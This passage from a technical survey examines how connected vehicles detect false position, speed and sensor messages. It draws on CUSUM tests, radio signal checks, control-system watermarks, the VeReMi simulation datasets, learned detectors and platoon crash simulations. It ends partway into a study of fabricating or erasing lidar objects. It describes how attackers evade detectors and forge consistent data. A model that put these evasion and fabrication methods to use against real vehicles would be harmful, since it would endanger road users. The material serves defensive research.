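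With b = 0.05 metres and h = 2 metres, the cumulative sum grows by 0.05 metres a second and raises the alarm after 40 seconds, when the position error is 4 metres. If b is 0.1 metres or more, the sum stays at zero and never raises the alarm. A smaller allowance would detect slower drifts, but an honest car whose speedometer reads 0.1 m/s too low produces the same innovations as this drift. The emergency stop is also a problem, because its 4-metre error exceeds h in a single step. The receiver could predict the stop from the car's reported braking, but the sender supplies that figure too.

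Some versions of the test add up the size of each innovation but ignore its direction, so they are poor at detecting a drift hidden in noise. If an honest agent's innovations have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a drift of 0.1 metres per step raises their average size by only about 2 per cent.

The liar can also defeat the test completely by reporting a speed of 20.1 m/s. All the innovations are then zero, and its messages are identical to those an honest car travelling slightly faster would send.

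Predictions work better in a factory, where the operator knows the commands that drive the process and the effect of a valve setting is easier to predict than a driver's next move. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) argue in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* that even an attacker who hides how it broke into a plant's computers cannot hide the harm it wants to cause, because the false data will not match the plant's expected behaviour. They claim that checking for this mismatch detects attacks well in certain control systems, with negligible false alarms. False readings that fit the model can still pass in a plant, as they can in the power grid. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that a detector that only monitors the system can fail against an attacker with a model of the system and access to some of its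 inputs and outputs.

At the bend, there is little data on which to base a prediction. The warning may be the first message that mentions the stopped vehicle, and an attacker can easily keep a false report of a stationary object consistent by repeating the same position.

### The radio signal as a second measurement

The radio signal that carries a message weakens as it travels. In open space, its strength falls by a factor of four, or 6 decibels, each time the distance doubles. If a car claims to be 100 metres away but is really 200 metres away, its signal arrives 6 decibels weaker than it would from 100 metres.

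Steven So tested this idea in his master's thesis, *Self-reliant misbehavior detection in V2X networks* (2019). He used the VeReMi simulation, in which attackers lie about their positions in five ways, and added the receivers' positions to the data. For each metre of distance between sender and receiver, he calculated the mean and standard deviation of signal strength in honest messages. He classed a message as anomalous if its signal strength was more than three standard deviations from the mean for the distance it claimed.

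The thesis compares three rules for turning anomalous messages into a verdict on the sender. The first flags a sender after one anomalous message, and the second flags it only when most of its messages are anomalous. The third keeps a running score that gives more weight to recent messages. Across all five attacks, the results were:

| Rule | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One anomalous message | 84.2% | 92.9% |
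| Most messages anomalous | 62.8% | 99.96% |
| Running score | 83.7% | 95.9% |

The signal was most useful against attackers that shifted all their reported positions by a constant amount. A car that does this seems to move normally, so its messages agree with one another. Two machine-learning classifiers that used only the message contents caught 18 and 19 per cent of these attackers, while the running score caught 72 per cent. When the shift changed randomly from message to message, the messages became inconsistent, and the classifiers did slightly better than the signal.

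The figures in the table and the overall accuracy that So reports imply that about 31 per cent of the senders were attackers, and that the running score wrongly flagged about 1.6 per cent of the honest ones. If only one sender in a thousand were lying, about one flag in twenty would be correct. The signal strengths also came from a simulator. The thesis finds that their overall pattern is similar to that of real measurements, but it does not test the detection rules on real roads. The receiver would need to know the normal signal strengths for each location there, which the thesis suggests roadside units could supply.

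These results assume that attackers transmit at a fixed power. An attacker that is 200 metres away and claims to be at 100 metres could hide the lie by transmitting at four times the normal power. The extra power would make the lie easier to detect for a receiver on the other side. If that receiver is also 200 metres from the attacker but 300 metres from the false position, it would get a signal about 9.5 decibels stronger than it should expect from the claimed position. To deceive both receivers, the attacker would need to aim signals of different strengths at them. The second receiver's measurement helps the first only if the two can exchange results, and on a quiet road there may be no second receiver.

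Signal strength doesn't show direction, so a car ahead and a car behind at the same distance look alike. An antenna array can measure the signal's angle of arrival, but it requires more equipment, and reflections can distort the measurement. The Doppler shift, a change in frequency caused by relative motion, shows how fast the sender is approaching or receding. At the 5.9 GHz frequency that cars use, a closing speed of 30 m/s shifts the signal by about 590 hertz, or one part in ten million. An attacker can imitate the shift by changing its transmission frequency, and two cars moving at the same velocity produce no shift.

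Measurement errors also force designers to make their tests lenient. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) includes an optional test that compares a sender's claimed distance with an estimate from its signal. The test drops suspicious reports but does not lower trust in their senders, because in early trials noise caused so many wrong rejections that honest cars lost trust. The tolerance is 100 per cent of the estimated distance, so a claim fails only if it is more than twice the estimate, and a sender that pretends to be closer than it is always passes.

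All these measurements test the sender's position or motion. The lying agent at the bend reports both truthfully, so it passes the tests.

A receiver can occasionally use the radio signal to check a claim about something else. Rain weakens the very high-frequency links that some connected cars may use, and *Weather Data Spoofing Attacks on Rain-Adaptive Millimeter-Wave Frequency Selection* (2026) studies attackers who send false weather reports so that a car picks an unsuitable frequency. The car can compare the signal quality it measures with the quality expected in the reported weather. The loss caused by rain grows in proportion to distance, which helps to distinguish it from the ordinary weakening of the signal. The detection rate falls to 19 per cent in rain of 10 mm an hour, although the attack also does less damage then. The check works because the rain lies between the two radios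 and affects the signal in a known way, whereas a stopped vehicle round a bend has no such simple effect.

### Secret disturbances and challenges

The lying sensor in the tank example succeeds because it can predict everything the controller does. The controller can prevent this by adding a small, secret random signal e, called a watermark, to each heater command. An honest sensor's readings will respond to the changes e causes, while a sensor that makes up its readings can't predict those changes.

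Mo and Sinopoli introduced the method in 2009 to catch replayed readings. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop during its attacks, as Satchidanandan and Kumar recount. With a watermark, an old recording contains the response to old random signals, so the controller can detect that it does not match the current ones.

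Satchidanandan and Kumar extend the idea to sensors that can report any value. Their controller applies two tests. In the first, it subtracts from each reading everything it can predict, including the effect of its watermark, and checks that the remainder has the variance of the natural disturbance. In the second, it leaves the watermark's effect in the remainder and checks that the variance is larger by the amount the watermark should add.

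To see why both tests are needed, suppose the natural disturbance has a variance of 4 and the watermark adds 1. A sensor that invents its readings with a disturbance of variance 4 fails the first test, because the controller subtracts a watermark that isn't there and raises the variance of the remainder from 4 to 5. If the sensor reduces its invented variance to 3, it passes the first test but fails the second, where the variance should be 5 but is 3.

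An insider that measures honestly and then alters the value is harder to catch, because its measurements already contain the response to the watermark. The paper proves that this insider can pass both tests only if the average squared distortion it adds to the disturbance tends to zero over time. The result holds even if every sensor reports false values, so a secret signal can replace the honest sensors that a majority vote would need, provided the controller is honest and knows how the system behaves.

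How much protection this gives depends on the system. Let d be the error in the reported value and v the distortion that the tests can see. The two are related by

d(k+1) = ad(k) + v(k+1)

Suppose a sensor always reports a temperature 10 degrees too high and a = 0.9, so that a disturbance fades over time. To keep the error at 10 degrees, the sensor must add a distortion of 1 at every step. This raises the average squared remainder in the first test from the expected 4 to 5, which exposes the sensor. For a car's position, a = 1, because each position is the previous position plus the distance travelled. A constant position error of 6 metres then needs no distortion after the first step, so the sensor can maintain it indefinitely.

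The guarantee also concerns the average over unlimited time. A single lie has no effect on that average, but one false report of an obstacle can cause a crash. Tests over a limited period can catch a sudden large change, but inevitably with some false alarms and delays.

Watermark designs also depend on assumptions about the attacker. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* notes that earlier designs assumed an attacker would not use live access to the communication channels to construct convincing false outputs, and proposes a stronger watermark. In *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro (2016) re-examine Mo and Sinopoli's approach against a more capable attacker, find weaknesses, and propose using several watermarks.

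The main obstacle for the driver at the bend is that a watermark works only if the receiver can influence what the sensor measures. A car in a platoon could vary its own speed slightly and check whether the car behind reports the changes, but the driver approaching the bend cannot disturb the lane beyond it. An attacker that reports its neighbour's speed correctly can also still report a stopped vehicle that does not exist.

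*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar principle inside a single sensor. Its system, PyCRA, first published in 2015, protects sensors that send out energy and measure what comes back, such as radar, ultrasound and magnetic wheel-speed sensors. The sensor changes its output at random moments, for example by switching it off. If a signal keeps arriving during the pause, somebody else must be producing it. An attacker can try to notice the pause and stop transmitting too, but its equipment needs time to react. PyCRA can lengthen that delay by first making its signal faint, so the attacker takes longer to notice a change.

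In a simulation by Shoukry and colleagues, a car braking on ice skids off the road when an attacker makes one rear wheel appear to turn more slowly than it does. PyCRA addresses attacks in which someone deceives an honest car's sensor. Tamper-resistant storage of the signing key offers no protection against these attacks.

Random challenges to a sensor do not catch an insider that alters the reading afterwards. The threat model excludes attackers with access to the sensor's hardware, firmware or software. A car's radar can correctly find an empty lane and pass every challenge, while malware elsewhere in the car replaces "clear" with "blocked" before the chip signs the message. A distant receiver never sees the challenges or the responses, and if the car sent the results, they would come from the sender whose honesty is in question.

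### Waiting for another observer

A mobile robot can sometimes move to get a second view. Similarly, a driver can treat the warning as unverified until their own car or another one has passed the bend. That car's observation may come too late to help the first driver, but later drivers can use it as evidence about the sender.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut's proposed system, CREST, combines delayed confirmation with the option of postponing a decision. A car within 250 metres of a reported event can observe it. The car compares earlier reports with what it sees and adjusts its trust in their senders, more for wrong reports than for correct ones. A central authority collects these judgements, gives each car a trust score, and eventually revokes the credentials of cars whose scores stay low.

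A car that is still 250 to 325 metres from the event cannot see it and has to rely on reports. It gives each one a weight:

weight = trust in sender × closeness to event × freshness

All three factors lie between 0 and 1. The car combines the reports into a margin, which is positive if the evidence favours a hazard and negative if it does not. It acts when the margin reaches 0.10 in either direction, and otherwise waits and checks again every second. Abasıkeleş-Turgut proves that one report can change the margin by at most its weight, so senders with low trust have little influence.

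A single report can still be enough. A new car starts with a trust score of 0.5. If it reports an event from 100 metres away, its closeness factor is 0.6, so a fresh report has a weight of 0.3. That is three times the threshold, and other cars act on it immediately. If the same car reported from 210 metres away, the weight would be 0.08, and they would wait. Under CREST, cars wait when evidence is weak or contradictory, but they would accept an unconfirmed warning from a new car that claims to be close to the hazard.

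In the simulations, 150 cars drove for 1,000 seconds through a grid of streets with 40 places where hazards appeared and disappeared. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the cars were attackers, and they used 14 kinds of attack, such as hiding real hazards, inventing false ones and misreporting their own positions. Among cars that had received at least one report, 5.7 per cent were still undecided when they no longer needed to decide. The study compares three ways of handling these undecided cars, with missed hazards measured as a share of all encounters with real hazards and unnecessary detours as a share of all encounters where the hazard was absent.

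| What an undecided car does | Missed hazards | Unnecessary detours |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its route | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| Follows its best guess | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Takes a detour | 8.8% | 12.6% |

Waiting also improved the decisions. In a smaller set of trials with the same trust scores, a version that decided as soon as it had one report missed 10.6 per cent of hazards and made unnecessary detours in 9.7 per cent of cases. A version that waited and used best guesses missed 9.5 per cent and made unnecessary detours in 8.0 per cent. The gain is modest, and the simulation assumed perfect radio reception, a trustworthy authority and no Sybil attacks.

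Trust scores are slow to expose a careful liar. On average, CREST took 288 seconds to revoke an attacker after its first attack. Some simulated attackers behaved honestly whenever their scores came close to the revocation limit. At 25 per cent attackers, this tactic reduced the F1 score for identifying attackers, which combines precision and detection rate, from 0.95 to 0.56. These attackers did not cause more wrong decisions than ordinary ones, because they had to tell the truth most of the time. But an attacker that needs only one successful lie can behave honestly until it tells that lie.

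With delayed confirmation, an honest driver can also be penalized, because the report looks false if the stopped vehicle drives away before the next car arrives. The observer therefore has to allow for how long such a hazard usually lasts, but a liar can exploit that allowance by claiming that the vehicle has just left.

Other researchers reject waiting. Abasıkeleş-Turgut describes a 2021 scheme, RTEAM, that treats an undecided car as unacceptable, and a 2026 scheme, MDF-TDM, whose designers argue that waiting for confirmation may cause significant delays. Their objection is reasonable close to a hazard, because a car travelling at 50 km/h crosses CREST's 75-metre decision zone in 5.4 seconds, and another observer may not pass in that time. But a driver can decide at once without treating the warning as certainly true or certainly false.

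### Choosing how to drive in the meantime

RTEAM chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which depends on how soon the car will reach the event and how many vehicles are behind it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vehicle is stopped beyond the bend on 1 per cent of approaches. The driver receives a warning on 90 per cent of those approaches and a false warning on 0.5 per cent of approaches when the lane is clear.

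In 10,000 approaches, there are 100 stopped vehicles, which produce 90 true warnings. The other 9,900 approaches produce about 50 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a warning is true is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.65

The warning has raised the probability of a hazard from 1 to 65 per cent, but about one warning in three is still false. The best response depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the costs, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

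| Action | Cost if lane is blocked | Cost if lane is clear | Expected cost after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 1,000 | 0 | 645 |
| Slow down | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 50 | 24 |

Ignoring the warning risks a collision with the stopped vehicle, and braking hard risks being hit from behind. Slowing down is slightly worse than braking hard if the lane is blocked, but much better if it is clear. Given the relative harm of these outcomes, slowing down is the best choice whenever the probability of a hazard is between about 0.2 and 83 per cent. Without a warning, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the driver can carry on at normal speed.

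Slowing down also lets the driver check the warning. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 53 metres to stop, and one at 10 m/s needs about 18. If the driver can see 40 metres of road after rounding the bend, only the slower car can stop in time once its driver or camera sees the vehicle.

Discarding every unconfirmed warning would eliminate the 50 false alarms in 10,000 approaches, but also the 90 true warnings. At the costs in the table, ignoring those 90 costs 90,000 units, while slowing down for all the warnings, true and false, costs about 1,900. Most of the benefit of a warning system comes from warnings about hazards that the driver cannot yet see and few others have reported, so always requiring confirmation would discard many of its most useful messages.

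The false-warning rate is the least certain number in the example, because attackers decide when to lie. If they raise it from 0.5 to 10 per cent, only about 8 per cent of warnings are true, but slowing down is still the best response. The 990 false warnings in 10,000 approaches would cause losses of about 2,000 units if drivers slow down and 49,500 if they brake hard. Attackers can still delay traffic, and drivers who repeatedly slow down for an empty lane may start to ignore the warnings.

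## Simulated traffic with false position and speed messages

Choosing how to respond to a warning requires estimates of how often warnings are false and how many false messages a detector would catch. Researchers get these estimates from simulated traffic because sending false messages on public roads would be dangerous and, according to *VeReMi*, field tests of attacks meant to cause accidents are prohibitively expensive.

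Most of these studies follow the same steps. A traffic simulator moves cars along a map, and a network simulator works out which cars receive each message. The researchers make some cars attackers and change the position or speed in their messages without changing how the cars drive. The simulation produces a log of every message each car received and a separate record of the true values. A detector then classifies each logged message, and the researchers compare the results with the true values.

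*VeReMi* scores each reception of a message separately, so a false message that reaches fifty cars counts fifty times. Results from dense traffic therefore dominate any average over the whole dataset.

### Three generations of test data

Before 2018, each research group built its own simulation, so readers couldn't compare one group's detector with another's. The first VeReMi dataset offered a common test. It contains 225 simulations, each covering 100 seconds of traffic in Luxembourg with 35 to 519 vehicles. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added sensor errors and many more attacks. The newest version, *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026), moved the simulation to the German city of Ingolstadt.

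| | 2018 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers | 10, 20 or 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Attack types | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| What attackers falsify | Position | Also speed, timing and identity | Also heading and acceleration |
| Sensor errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate test set | No | No | Yes |
| Signal strength recorded | Yes | No | No |

The 2026 dataset has urban and highway scenes, each simulated at two and seven in the morning, with normal, cautious or aggressive drivers. Aggressive drivers help test a detector because their genuine messages contain abrupt changes that it might mistake for false data. Six of the attacks are new, including one that reports a reversed heading and another that fakes braking.

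One attacker in the 2018 data always claims to be at the same point on the map. A learned detector trained and tested on the same streets could score well by memorising that point, but be useless anywhere else. Hermann and colleagues take their test data from different parts of the city from their training data, so memorising places doesn't improve a detector's score.

They report that their attacks are harder to detect than those of 2020. According to the paper's abstract on Ulm University's *Artur Hermann* page, they confirmed this with one state-of-the-art detector. This result makes high scores on the older data look dated. It is weaker evidence that the attacks themselves are harder to detect, because the roads, the drivers and the share of attackers also changed, and another detector might struggle with different attacks.

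Two features of the new dataset limit its use for testing detectors. Hermann and colleagues label a message as an attack only if at least one value deviates significantly from the truth. If an attacker keeps every deviation below that threshold, the messages count as honest, and detecting them counts as a false positive. The dataset also omits signal strength, which the 2018 version recorded and which So's thesis used to detect constant position shifts.

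### What simple rules catch

*VeReMi* tried four simple tests on its five attacks: the range and speed tests already described, a movement test that flags cars that hardly move between messages, and a test that flags cars that first appear close by.

| Attacker's claimed position | Range test | Speed test | Movement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same point | Good | Poor | Good |
| True position plus a constant shift | Weak | Fails | Fails |
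| Random point on the map | Good | Good | Fails |
| Random point near the car | Weak | Fairly good | Fails |
| Normal at first, then frozen | Weak | Fairly good | Best in dense traffic |

The constant shift was 250 metres in one direction and 150 in the other. It leaves the car's apparent movement unchanged, so the speed and movement tests both miss it. When 30 per cent of the cars were attackers, 30 per cent of the movement test's flags were correct at every threshold, the same as if messages had been flagged at random.

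The speed test also raises false alarms when honest cars brake for traffic lights, because the simulated cars send only one message a second.

When an attacker always reports the same false position, the range test works for cars far from that position and fails for cars near it. The nearby cars are the most likely to brake for the nonexistent vehicle, so averaging over all receivers makes the test look safer than it is.

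The fourth rule never did better than the others. However, none of the five attacks involves a wholly invented vehicle, for which a sudden appearance should be most revealing. *VeReMi* suggests that the rule might help against such an attack, but would probably need a lot of work because so few of its flags were correct.

### Learned detectors

A learned detector finds its own patterns in examples of honest and false messages. Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, in *Physics Joins AI*, trained a small neural network on eight kinds of misbehaviour from the 2020 data and combined it with physical rules. The network receives only the differences between five successive messages from a sender, so it cannot memorise places in Luxembourg.

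The rules compare each message with a prediction based on the previous one. A speed within 10 per cent of the prediction is fully plausible, a speed more than 25 per cent off is implausible, and plausibility falls steadily between those limits. Similar limits apply to position and to sudden changes in acceleration. A fourth rule treats any claimed position more than 220 metres away as implausible, which the researchers admit is a coarse approximation of radio range.

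The rules and the network each produce a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the verdicts differ, the combination uses the one with the higher confidence. The rules alone detected 86.4 per cent of false messages and wrongly flagged 9.5 per cent of honest ones. The next table gives the results for the network and for the combination, counting a false message as detected even if the network misclassified the attack.

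| Messages flagged | Network alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Random position | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Position with random shift | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Random speed | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Speed with random shift | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Position frozen, speed set to zero | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Replay of a random neighbour | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Replay of one chosen neighbour | 93.7% | 93.8% |
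| Honest messages | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Adding the rules hardly changes the detection rate, but it removes nearly all of the network's false alarms. The rules also make many mistakes, but few coincide with the network's mistakes or have high enough confidence to override its output.

The combination still misses about 6 per cent of messages that an attacker copies from one chosen neighbour. Each message was accurate when the neighbour sent it, and together the copies describe a consistent journey because a real car made it. When replayed after a short delay, they differ little from the neighbour's current messages.

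The 99.8 per cent result for the frozen position calls for caution. An attacker that claims to have stopped sends the same messages as a parked car, and the physical rules detect it mainly because the receiver still hears it when its claimed position should be out of range. The data contain no parked vehicles, as Ghiro and colleagues note, so a detector can score well by wrongly treating any car that stays still as an attacker. At the bend, that detector might reject a true message from a car that had broken down.

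Other errors come from the simulator. About 10 per cent of successive message pairs imply impossible driving, such as a complete reversal of direction, probably because messages between them were lost. A simulated car can also turn a right-angled corner in a tenth of a second. Real cars vary the interval between messages depending on how they are moving. Ghiro and colleagues want manufacturers to release real message records so that researchers can calibrate their detectors.

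There can be more kinds of attacker than the eight in that test. *VEHIGAN*, by Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues, trained a detector on honest messages alone so that it would flag anything unusual. One network learns to generate realistic message sequences, and a second learns to tell them from real ones. In the process, the second network learns what honest driving looks like and can then score new messages. The detector keeps several of these scoring networks and uses a random selection each time, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a message that will pass.

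Shahriar and colleagues tested their detector on 35 attacks and compared it with other anomaly detectors. It did best on 20, especially those that changed heading and rate of turn together to imitate a manoeuvre. They describe its performance on the other 15 as comparable. They chose which networks to keep by testing them on sample attacks, so the detector's design already reflected some information about the attacks it was later tested on.

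Of those 35 attacks, 29 falsify a single field without changing the related ones, so high scores on them are little evidence that a detector can catch an attacker who keeps every field consistent.

Shahriar and colleagues also tested the detector against attackers who made tiny changes designed to mislead it. For one kind of attack, they report a relative reduction of about 92 per cent in the false-positive rate. That could be a fall from 50 to 4 per cent or from 1.25 to 0.1 per cent, and only the second might be tolerable in a car.

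### False messages in a platoon

Message logs can be used to test whether a detector notices false messages, but not whether those messages would cause a crash, because the cars' movements are already fixed. Testing for crashes requires a simulation in which cars act on the false messages. Platoons are a natural test because their cars follow so closely that they depend on one another's messages.

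Ghiro and colleagues simulated a platoon of four cars on a highway. The leader's speed varied around 100 km/h, and the followers kept a half-second gap, or about 15 metres. One car then began sending false messages. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times.

| False data | Collisions without detector | Collisions with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 100% | 0% |
| Random position | 100% | 0% |
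| Frozen position and zero speed | 100% | 0% |
| Position with random shift | 0% | 0% |
| Random or shifted speed | 0% | 0% |
| Replayed messages | Some | Fewer, but not zero |

In most runs, the detector flagged the first false message it received, and the slowest cases needed four or five. The cars sent ten messages a second, so detection took at most half a second. When the detector flags a platoon member, the cars begin to rely on radar and gradually increase the distance between them to about 35 metres, which took roughly 23 seconds in one example. They then drive independently.

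The network was trained only on city traffic, so its success on a highway suggests that the differences between messages carry over from one kind of road to another. But the attacks were the same eight as in training, so the test does not show how the detector would handle an unfamiliar one.

The collisions also depend on how the followers measure the gap. The simulated controller relies heavily on the distance to the car ahead, and evidently calculates it from reported positions until an alarm switches it to radar. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres between messages. If it keeps reporting the same position, the second message places it 2.8 metres behind its true position, while a follower's radar measures the real gap. A controller that always compared reported positions with radar could detect the mismatch within a few messages, without any training on attacks.

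However, the third car in a platoon can use radar to measure its distance only to the second car, which blocks its view of the leader. If the third car also uses the leader's messages, it needs the second car to confirm them, and the second car may be part of the attack.

*AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) studied platoons of six cars, which a seventh sometimes joined. The leader drove at 50, 80, 100 or 150 km/h. Depending on the controller, the cars kept either a fixed gap of 5 metres or a time gap of 0.5 or 0.8 seconds. The attacker was either the leader or the third car. Some attacks falsified position, speed or acceleration alone, and others falsified them together so that the values obeyed the laws of motion.

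Their detector is a transformer, a neural network that processes all parts of a sequence at once. It checks one second of movement data for signs that a false message has affected a car. The researchers labelled a moment as an attack if the car's data differed from those in an otherwise identical simulation with no attacker, so the detector recognises the effects of a false message after the car has begun to respond.

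The headline F1 score of 0.95 is for one car's own model, which decides once a second. The model for the whole platoon scores 0.89 when it decides every tenth of a second. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does nothing, a 5-metre gap closes in about 1.1 seconds. A detector that decides once a second could therefore leave almost no time to brake, and Li and colleagues warn that such a delay could be catastrophic.

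Even the score of 0.89 overstates the detector's performance, because it averages the results for attacks and normal driving, and normal driving is much more common. By Li and colleagues' counts for decisions made every half second, the platoon model detects 93 per cent of attacked moments and wrongly flags 13 per cent of normal ones. About one alarm in three is false, which gives a precision of 67 per cent for attacks, but the reported precision, averaged over both classes, is 91 per cent.

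Combining the detector with other evidence may help more than refining it. Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues (2025) simulated three attacks on cars following one another under automatic control. According to Ulm University's summary of the results, a system that combined several security mechanisms had 86 per cent fewer crashes than one that used a single mechanism, such as misbehaviour detection.

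### From a false message to a collision

In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) built a simulation with 76 attack profiles. Its false messages can affect a whole network of streets, whereas a platoon has one controller and a few cars. Cars that receive a message may speed up or brake, and their next messages report the new movement, so one car's reaction can influence others.

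The researchers simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. In the runs with attacks, 374 of the vehicles were attackers, and 150 of the honest cars could react to messages. The researchers ran the simulation once with no attacks, once for each of nine groups of attacks, and once with all nine groups combined.

| Attacks | Collisions | Collisions linked to an attacked message |
|---|---|---|
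| None | 66 | 0 |
| False speed and motion | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| False vehicle dimensions | 66 | 0 |
| Flooding with messages | 65 | 0 |
| Attacks on particular safety applications | 60 | 1 |
| All combined | 66 | 7 |

False speeds did the most damage here but caused no collisions in the platoon tests. The platoon controller relied mainly on position, while these cars used reported speeds to set their own speed and to predict whether another car would cross their path at an intersection. The danger of a false message depends on the software that receives it, so a detection score that treats all false messages alike is a poor measure of safety.

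In one crash, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s, or 166 km/h. The car behind, also almost stationary, accelerated towards a target of 18 m/s and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s. A working radar would have shown a stationary obstacle directly ahead. The simulator normally limits cars to a safe following speed, but Gaber and colleagues disabled that limit while a car was obeying these speed commands.

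The 66 collisions in honest traffic also make it hard to judge small differences, because Gaber and colleagues ran each case only once. If collisions varied between runs as independent rare events do, two identical cases would typically differ by about 11. Every group of attacks except false speed had a collision count within 10 of the honest case. The fall to 60 collisions under attacks on safety applications may therefore be chance, and so may the rise to 76.

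Collision counts can miss effects too. False vehicle dimensions left the total at 66, but encounters in which two cars were less than 1.5 seconds from colliding rose from 794 to 861. The number of messages mattered little, since flooding roughly doubled the attackers' transmissions without adding collisions.

In the simulation, a false report also affected traffic indirectly, through an honest car. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, so a car that received the message began to move. That car truthfully reported its own movement, and a second car accelerated in response. No check on the first car's message could have found anything wrong, because the message was correct. A receiver would also have been mistaken to count the reports from the attacker and the first car as independent evidence, because the attacker's message had caused the first car to move.

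Editing saved logs, as Hermann and colleagues do, cannot reproduce this chain because the cars in the log never react. It is faster, though, since researchers can add a new attack without rerunning the traffic simulation. Gaber and colleagues needed three to four hours for each run, and they have not yet added misbehaviour detection.

### How many alarms would be right

All these simulations contain far more attackers than anyone would expect on an ordinary road. Researchers need enough attacks to measure the detection rate, but the choice also affects how reliable an alarm appears. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest senders. If a share p of senders are attackers, the share of alarms that are right is

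0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

For a million senders, this gives:

| Share of attackers | Attackers flagged | Honest senders flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285,000 | 7,000 | 97.6% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 8,000 | 96.0% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row. With attackers at 20 per cent, as in the 2026 dataset, an authority that revoked the certificate of every flagged sender would be wrong about one in 25. With one attacker in 10,000, it would revoke the certificates of about 105 honest senders for each attacker's.

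For half the alarms to be correct at that rate, the detector could flag only about one honest sender in 10,500. Current simulations are too small to show that a detector meets this limit. The busiest runs of the 2018 dataset have about 500 vehicles, of which perhaps 400 are honest. Even if none of the 400 triggers an alarm, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.7 per cent. Researchers would need to test roughly 32,000 honest senders without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,500.

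The combined detector of Ghiro and colleagues flagged 0.0 per cent of honest messages, but this figure has the same problem, since a rate of 0.04 per cent would also round to 0.0. In their platoon, each car receives 30 messages a second in total from the other three, and a single flag is enough to break up the platoon. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.04 per cent would cause a false alarm about every 83 seconds. The real rate may be lower, because messages arrive more often in the platoon than in the data behind the 0.0 per cent figure, which should make prediction easier.

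Requiring two receivers to agree before an authority acts can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose each receiver uses a detector that flags 95 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of honest senders. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag 90 per cent of attackers but only 0.01 per cent of honest senders. With one attacker in 10,000 senders, the share of alarms that are correct rises from under 1 per cent to about 47 per cent. But an honest car with a faulty satellite positioning unit sends the same wrong position to both receivers, so both are likely to flag it.

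## Experiments with vehicles that share what their sensors see

The attackers in most of those simulations lied about their own position and speed. When vehicles share what their sensors see, attackers can lie about other objects too, but receivers also have more to compare, because several cars may have watched the same place. Most of the experiments use lidar, which sweeps laser beams around the car and records where each one hits something. About ten times a second, it produces a set of three-dimensional points called a point cloud.

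Cars can share this data in three forms. In early fusion, each car sends its raw points, and the receiver merges them with its own before looking for objects. In intermediate fusion, each car runs the first part of a neural network on its points and sends the resulting feature map, a grid of numbers describing each patch of road. The receiver combines the maps and completes the detection. In late fusion, each car sends a list of the objects it has detected, usually as boxes with a position and speed.

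| Data shared | What a receiver can compare | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | Whether the points fit the sensor's geometry, and whether two cars' points show the same surfaces | Software can generate false points that fit the geometry |
| Feature maps | Whether the values are in their normal range, how far two maps differ, and which objects each map yields on its own | The numbers have no simple physical meaning |
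| Object lists | Whether other cars that could see the place list the same object | The receiver cannot inspect the evidence behind a box |

Raw points and feature maps preserve more detail than object lists but take up scarce radio capacity. According to *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2026), this is why the current European and US standards use object lists. Collective Perception Messages carry such lists.

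### Fabricated and removed objects

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that one insider can make a victim car detect a fake object or miss a real one wherever the attacker chooses. The attacker controls the software and hardware of one participating car and can send any data it likes, but it cannot break the cryptography or take over every other car. The study excludes laser attacks on a victim's sensors. The false data must arrive on time, so the attacker prepares each false frame from the previous frame while the other cars are still scanning.

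To fabricate a car in raw points, the attacker places a computer model of a car at the target position and calculates where its laser beams would have hit the model. It then replaces the real points on those beams with the calculated ones. Removing a car is harder, because honest cars still send points from its surface. Replacing the attacker's own points with points representing bare ground worked in only 5 per cent of cases. The researchers instead used repeated trials to design a shape whose points, laid over the real car, stop the detector from recognising the car.

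When vehicles share feature maps, the attacker calculates which changes would raise or lower the detector's confidence at the target, and alters the map only within a 5-by-5-metre square around the target. This requires a copy of the neural network, which every participant has. The calculation took 89 milliseconds on average, just within one lidar cycle.

Zhang and colleagues count 211 traffic scenarios in their introduction, while their description of the simulated data gives 300 cases each for fabricated and removed objects. Each case lasts ten frames and involves three to five connected cars. The success rates were:

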